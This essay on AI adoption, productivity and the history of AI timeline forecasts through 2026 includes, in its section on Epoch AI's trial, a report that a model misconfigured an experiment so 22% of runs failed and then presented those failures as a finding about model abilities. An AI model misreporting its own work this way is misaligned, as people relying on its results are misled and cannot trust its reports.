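| Cost of a mistake compared with the value of a correct result | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| the same | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.9999% |

Now suppose a person can check each result and throw out the bad ones. If a result is correct with probability p, a correct result is worth v, and checking a result takes effort worth k, then the system is worth using when p · v > k, or p > k/v. If k is a tenth of v, the system breaks even at 10% accuracy.

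How easily people can catch errors, and how much harm those errors do, explains much of the order in which products arrived. A reader of a web page can tolerate a clumsy translation, and someone dictating a letter can see the mistakes on the screen. LeCun's check reader left uncertain checks to people. Passengers in a driverless taxi cannot review its decisions in time, and an error may kill someone. AI-written proofs are at the other extreme, because the proof checker Lean can reject thousands of bad attempts with almost no effort from a mathematician.

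MYCIN is the main exception. It did about as well as specialists, and a doctor could have overruled it, but it took too long to use. DEC, by contrast, kept using XCON despite its early faults, because staff could correct the orders and the company had no better way to do the job. So reliability matters most once a system fits into somebody's work.

### Reorganizing work around a technology

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Stanford economic historian Paul David thought electricity had gone through a similar period. His *Computer and Dynamo* compares the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. He published a short version of the argument in 1990.

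Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet at the turn of the century, only 3% of homes used electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figures as reported in *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, an article about his work.

Much of the delay came from factory buildings designed around steam power. A single large engine drove every machine through belts. History News Network says owners built these factories with many floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports that owners who merely replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor gained almost nothing. The big gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy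 overhead shafts, so architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

Few owners wanted to abandon a steam-powered factory that still made money. In his 1990 paper, David reported that electric motors provided just over half of factory power by the early 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. Productivity in American manufacturing began to grow faster at about that time. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright attribute this to the new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

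Some economists objected that electrification and computerization had little in common, and David later defended the comparison with further evidence. Software is easier to install than a new factory, but the Thai eye clinics that could not darken a room faced a problem much like the one David described. DEC avoided some reorganization by changing XCON to suit its factories.

#### The productivity J-curve

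Reorganization also distorts productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a new technology needs investments, such as staff training and new procedures, that national accounts mostly don't record.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around a new system, so output falls from 100 units to 90 and productivity seems to have dropped by 10%. But the company has also produced a redesign worth about ten units. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured output grows by 33%, from 90 to 120, although the true increase is 20%, from 100 to 120. A chart of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

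Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this idea to computer hardware and software in the United States. When they counted the hidden investments, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. They inferred the size of these investments partly from companies' stock market values, so the estimate depends on investors having valued those companies sensibly.

The J-curve can explain why a useful technology has not yet raised productivity, but a useless one would produce the same initial dip. Companies that hired staff to build expert systems in 1985 also paid for training and new procedures, and many of them never saw the productivity gains that are supposed to follow the dip.

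### The AI effect

Slow periods also seem to have produced less than they did because people stop calling a technology AI once it works. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called this an "odd paradox", in which other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. A well-known version of the idea, that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet", is often credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

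This "AI effect" is almost as old as computers. Moravec notes that people called the first electronic calculating machines "giant brains", but hardly anyone now thinks of arithmetic as intelligent. Kasparov thought he saw an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue's play, but its builders said the machine had no intelligence.

The AI effect makes the 1990s and 2000s look especially unproductive, even though neural networks were reading checks and people were dictating letters to programs built on statistical research. Some researchers also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad reputation with funders.

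It is sometimes fair to stop calling a program AI once it works. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it was reasonable to conclude that playing chess well takes less general intelligence than people had thought. The AI effect also explains only why people overlook products that existed, not why MYCIN failed to reach hospitals or why there were no driverless taxis in 2005. Since ChatGPT, the bias has partly reversed, because companies have a reason to describe even ordinary software as AI.

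### Business use in 2026

In late 2026 AI use was widespread but often infrequent. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported that December in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The Census figure is probably lower than Gallup's partly because it counts a small shop the same as a company with thousands of employees.

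Profits had changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were both flat at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Competition could explain the flat margins, because it forces companies to pass savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is better evidence that most of these companies had not yet become much more productive.

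A general shortage of computing power is an unlikely cause. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology had.

#### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

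There is better evidence that reliability is still a problem. In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee.

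That does not mean they did 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who did not check the set-up might have published the mistake.

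Newer models also fell short in November, when Hong reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would have, but models tended to stick with their first attempt and favoured their own output over better work by people.

Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason AI's economic impact lags behind its benchmark scores. The cost formula implies that the value of a nearly correct report depends on how much work it takes to find the errors. Software companies can test much of their code automatically, which may be one reason computing firms use AI more than most businesses.

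The trial does not measure how much reorganization would help, because the models were doing jobs that Epoch had designed for people, much like an electric motor put where the steam engine used to be. An organization designed around AI might divide the work differently and leave people only the parts that need judgment. The survey figures cannot show whether companies are still reorganizing or the models are not good enough, since profits would be flat in either case.

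### How quickly companies can change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to spread slowly. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products people build with them, and from the changes organizations make to use those products. They expect these changes to take decades, as they did with electricity, however fast the methods improve. In medicine and other areas where mistakes can kill, they think testing and regulation will slow adoption further.

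Narayanan and Kapoor were not impressed by early user numbers. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but the two cited an estimate that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, so the number of people who have tried one is a poor measure of how much their work has changed.

Dario Amodei thinks AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies, though not instantly. The rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue is some evidence for this. But he also expects delays large enough to matter to the company. He told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought computing power on the assumption that such growth would continue and the revenue arrived even a year late.

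Revenue is a better measure than the number of users, because customers don't usually keep paying for something they never use. But fast-growing revenue can come from a few industries, and Anthropic sells a lot to programmers. Its revenue growth shows that some companies have adopted AI quickly, but it doesn't show that a typical hospital or food company will.

Based on figures available in 2026, companies have started using AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors. A quarter of American businesses used AI four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas electric motors supplied less than a twentieth of factory power two decades after the first power stations. This comparison overstates AI's lead, because a business counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, so use is also deepening. So far, though, profits and revenue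 per worker have stayed flat, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the way companies work will change more slowly.

The two sides disagree most about what will happen once a model can do a whole job to a professional standard. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch soon began to automate part of that work. If most employers reacted like that, Amodei would be right, but Epoch may not be typical because it is a small organization whose staff study AI.

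## What researchers came to expect

In 1960 Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist, forecast that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation. He also forecast that programs would match the brain at solving problems within ten years. Thomas Haigh, who quotes both forecasts in Communications of the ACM, notes that Simon expected fewer people to work as scientists and executives and more to drive elephants and push wheelbarrows.

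Simon was wrong by decades, and such failures made later researchers wary of bold forecasts. Since 2023, many cautious researchers have underestimated AI progress.

### Confidence before the failures

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects forecasts that failed or are still open, lists several more by pioneers of the field:

| Made | Who | Forecast | What happened |
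|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer as world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines able to do any human work within twenty years | No such machine existed in 1985 |
| 1965 | I. J. Good, mathematician | An "ultraintelligent machine" more likely than not by 2000 | Nobody had built one |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky | Average human intelligence in three to eight years | SHRDLU's successors could not leave the blocks world |
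| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Humanlike computers by about 2010 | Neural networks could not yet recognise everyday photographs reliably |

(Minsky later said that the magazine that printed his forecast had misquoted him.)

Moravec extrapolated from a measured trend, the growth of computing power, whereas Simon and Newell had only a few programs as evidence. The field had gone from having no such programs to having ones that proved theorems within a couple of years, but nobody had measured how quickly they improved, and the combinatorial explosion made each further step harder than the last.

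Haigh points out that people made equally optimistic forecasts about computer graphics and databases, and that those fields eventually did better than promised. A sceptic in 1960 could not have identified AI as the field that would fall short from its leaders' confidence alone.

### Caution after the failures

After the expert systems industry collapsed, researchers learned to promise less. *The New York Times* reported in 2005 that some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they feared people would take them for "wild-eyed dreamers".

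Researchers also chose narrower problems. Unlike someone who proposed to build a thinking machine, someone who proposed to lower the error rate on a fixed set of telephone calls could show results before the grant ran out. Nils Nilsson of Stanford complained in 1995 that the field had lost sight of general intelligence and was building specialised tools instead.

Researchers became embarrassed to talk about general intelligence. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, recalled that other researchers regarded anyone who brought it up as eccentric at best. Much of this caution was good for the science, because researchers could use fixed tests such as Switchboard and ImageNet to see which methods worked. But it also discouraged them from asking what would happen if their methods kept improving.

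### Views of risk in the 2010s

Many prominent researchers thought that the dangers of very capable AI were too remote to study. In 2008 and 2009, the field's main American association convened a panel, which doubted that AI would ever improve itself explosively. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about people developing malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". The next year Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

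In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years and 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years. Another 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They had a point, because a fellow who expected it in 30 years could still have thought the safety problem would take 30 years to solve.

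Russell often told the story of how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is possible, though not how often this happens.

The sceptics had good evidence that forecasts of imminent general intelligence were unreliable. But forecasts can be too late as well as too early, and decades of premature promises did not justify Brooks's confidence about the next few hundred years.

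### What the surveys found

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, the dates given for when machines will match people depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

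Later surveys by Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts used two stricter definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to AI Impacts. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. The median dates for a 50% chance were:

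| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months. ChatGPT came out during that period.

The two columns contradict each other. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both definitions concern what is feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect, meaning that the wording of a question changes the answer. Researchers who picture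 a list of tasks evidently give earlier dates than those who picture a surgeon or a priest.

Analysts also have to make choices to turn the survey answers into a date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. If a researcher gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50, their date for a 50% chance comes entirely from the curve the analyst chose.

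The survey results also depend on who replied. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, so only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association whose fellows Etzioni had surveyed, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed a "doomer" point of view. The organisers found that most groups they could compare had replied at similar rates, but that does not show whether others declined for the same reason as Dietterich.

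The same survey found that half the respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers that suggests they are mostly not concerned about this. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the risk at 5% and still worry more about false information or lost jobs.

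#### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for April and May 2026. The panel forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system on sale that does at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system could cost up to five times as much as a person.

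The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. So the date 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the two medians gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds would come in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions need not combine so neatly.)

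The panel's expectations had risen only slightly since the summer of 2025. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The same survey's short-term forecasts already looked too low. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts who underestimated progress over the next eight months may also have underestimated it over the next 25 years. But the panel's definition of AGI requires far more than completing long software tasks, so an expert could consistently expect rapid progress on METR's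 tasks and still date AGI to the 2050s.

### Four readings of the same history

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from the history of AI that researchers should stop building their own knowledge into programs. *The Bitter Lesson*, his short essay from March 2019, describes a pattern he had seen in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build what they know about the subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method wins by using much more computing power for search or learning.

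Speech recognition fits Sutton's lesson well, since IBM's statistical methods beat the systems that ARPA's researchers had built with many levels of linguistic knowledge. But the lesson does not predict when such methods will win. Someone who applied it in 1985 would have backed neural networks over expert systems and then waited 27 years for AlexNet.

Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people still supplied much of the ingenuity. Convolutional networks, for example, work partly because their designers built in the assumption that a dog is still a dog when it moves across the picture. Sutton's lesson holds up better for detailed facts about a subject, such as XCON's rules, than for broad assumptions like this one.

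Brooks came to distrust extrapolation. In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, he noted that the memory of a $400 iPod had doubled repeatedly, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had kept doubling every year, it would have passed 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because few people needed more room for music. He also warned that when a machine does something well, people assume it has all the abilities of a person who can do the same thing, which is still worth remembering when reading benchmarks. But his distrust of forecasts led him to predict that driverless taxis would arrive eight years later than they did.

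Dario Amodei drew the opposite lesson from his years at OpenAI, where he watched scaling trends continue after colleagues had doubted them. Trusting those trends served him well with language models, but he admits that the exponential could peter out, as one did in Brooks's iPod example.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had believed in neural networks through the long slow period, but they did not expect human-level AI soon. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He changed his mind partly because GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. This suggested to him that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Bengio told the US Senate that July that he had thought human-level AI was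 decades or even centuries away, but that it might now come within two decades or even a few years.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, disagreed, arguing that language models would not lead to human-level AI. All three had lived through the same lean years, so that experience can't explain their disagreement, which was about what GPT-4's performance meant.

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

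At the start of 2025, industry leaders gave very early dates for human-level AI or better. Sam Altman expected AI to surpass the best human in any specialty by 2030, Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026, and Amodei expected systems "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Roytburg (2025) collected these forecasts in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* after the mood had changed.

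GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many people who had expected a leap. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that anyone GPT-5 had nudged towards their view might have misunderstood it, since their argument is about how slowly organisations change. The disappointment was also a poor guide to the trend, because with GPT-5 included, METR's best 50% time horizon was still doubling about every seven months.

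In October, Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He called the work of current AI agents "slop" and said the industry was pretending otherwise. He described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than many others, but still thought ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline". Around the same time, Sutton called language models a "dead end". He thinks machines should learn from their own experience instead of from human writing, although many people had read his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for making language models bigger.

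Researchers disagreed in private too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but they also work among people who believe in rapid progress, and they often own shares in their companies.

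The mood changed again in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Stephanie Chan, a signatory, wrote that progress had surprised her "again and again", however often she updated her predictions. A good forecaster's predictions should be too high about as often as too low, so someone whose predictions keep missing in the same direction should adjust them by more than feels natural each time.

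#### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, checked 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months mostly took between six and eighteen months.

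| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | The *AI 2027* scenario: $38 billion | about $65 billion |
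| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had forecast a similar advance in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

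One of Todd's explanations concerns the flat part of the exponential. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points, like a rise from 10% to 12%, but on a steady logarithmic trend it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%. He also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one.

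Todd's evidence is strong for benchmarks and revenue but covers one unusually fast period. Most of the missed forecasts probably share one cause, the success of reinforcement learning for reasoning, so they are not independent. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

#### Other scorecards

Other checks had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a group's median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasts were 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. But many of the forecasters had an advantage. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that while the survey was running, OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score of about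 24%, which already exceeded the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025. The later forecasters raised their numbers accordingly.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found only one of five settled forecasts correct. The correct one was for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses include Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code that year.

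The ledger covers the most prominent predictions, so most of its entries will be exaggerations. It is still consistent with Todd's findings. Prominent forecasts tend to be about jobs and products, which depend on people reorganising work, while most of the forecasts that proved too cautious were about test scores. Amodei's forecast about code also fits Todd's rule for company leaders, because it came true at many companies in 2026.

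Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, is the best-known forecaster to have predicted progress only slightly too fast. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in that scenario. Kokotajlo has also graded his August 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in Asterisk magazine's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. In mid-2026 his group moved its forecast dates slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

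#### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-informed doubters. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected systems at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

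His argument starts from mathematics, where models went from barely managing school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that these models prove things but show little sign of asking deep questions. But he thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts, whereas an AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and a computer can test whether the recipe works. If so, AI could make a lot of progress through persistence and wide reading.

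He also cites evidence that the speed-up has begun. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used internal coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over the summer.

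These figures show heavy use, and METR's is evidence of faster results. They give weaker support for expecting AI experts in every field. Testing a training recipe can require expensive computing, which even a clever researcher cannot always avoid. When Epoch AI tried models on its own research, they also fell short of its standards. Patel's forecast therefore depends on whether the parts of research that a computer can check are the ones that limit progress.

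Other people's expectations were shifting in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reported that month in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

### What a flat stretch can show

A field that looks flat now is not necessarily close to a breakthrough, even though AI looked flat before its last one. Most successful lines of research were once flat, but the chance that a flat line of research will succeed can still be very low.

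Suppose that 100 of 1,000 lines of research will eventually pay off, 90 of them after a flat decade and ten quickly, as XCON did. The 900 that never pay off are also flat. Of the 990 flat lines, 90, or about 9%, eventually succeed. An observer who didn't know whether a line was flat would put its chance of success at 10%. Learning that it had a flat decade therefore slightly lowers the estimate, even though nine out of ten successes had one.

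The general rule is Bayes' rule again, written with odds:

odds of payoff after a flat decade = odds before × P(flat | payoff) / P(flat | no payoff)

When both kinds of research are usually flat, the fraction is close to 1 and we learn almost nothing from the observation. It would be informative only if failures looked different, for instance if hopeless ideas collapsed within a year. In AI, they often don't seem to. Douglas Lenat's project Cyc, for example, ran for decades.

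#### Survivorship bias

The inference feels stronger than it is because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. In the example above, interviewers will want to talk to the 90 researchers whose flat decade ended well. All of them can truthfully say that people doubted the work, that nothing seemed to happen for years, and that they kept going and succeeded. Few people will interview the other 900, who could truthfully say only the first two things.

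The best-known people who tell this story belong to the first group. Hinton won a Nobel Prize, and Amodei and Altman run two of the largest AI companies. Bernard Widrow's group also persisted for years with two-layer networks before giving up, but speakers rarely mention it when they discuss the flat part of the exponential.

Selection also works in the other direction. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists forecasts that failed or are still open, but none that came true, so it doesn't show what share of all forecasts failed. In the forecasts it lists, the pioneers all expected AI too soon. A fair record would also include Lighthill's belief that programs could learn to recognise only a tiny vocabulary, and Marcus's "pure fantasy". Simon's mistake in 1960 is weak evidence against Patel's forecast in 2026, because the two men reasoned from quite different programs.

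#### The reply from measured trends

People who trust the curves have a good answer to these objections. They say their reasoning rests on something they have measured growing steadily while visible results stay flat, not on the flatness itself, and that most failed research never had such a trend.

In the same example, suppose that 60% of the flat lines that later succeed improve steadily on some measure during the flat decade, compared with 15% of those that never succeed. That makes 54 successes and 135 failures with a trend. An observer who sees such a trend can put the chance of success at 54 out of 189, or 29%, about three times as high as before. The percentages are invented, but any trend that is more common among successes than among failures raises the estimated chance of success.

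The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* compares ChatGPT's arrival to the sea drawing back before a tsunami while most people on the beach carried on as normal. The comparison assumes that a tsunami is coming, but the sea also draws back at every low tide. A person on the beach needs other evidence of a tsunami, such as a seismograph reading. For language models, the 2020 scaling law was evidence of this kind, because Kaplan and colleagues published it before GPT-3 and it continued to hold.

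Trends in AI results are a more trustworthy basis for forecasts than trends in computing power, because they leave less to guess. Moravec's trend in computing power was real and continued, but his date also depended on a guess about how much computing a mind needs and on the assumption that software would keep up. Todd had only to choose which stretch of METR's trend line to extend, and his forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach about six hours by the end of 2026 was on course in October. Extending the same line to AGI requires another guess about how long a task a system must be able to complete to do every desk job, so experts who agree about the line can still give dates decades apart.
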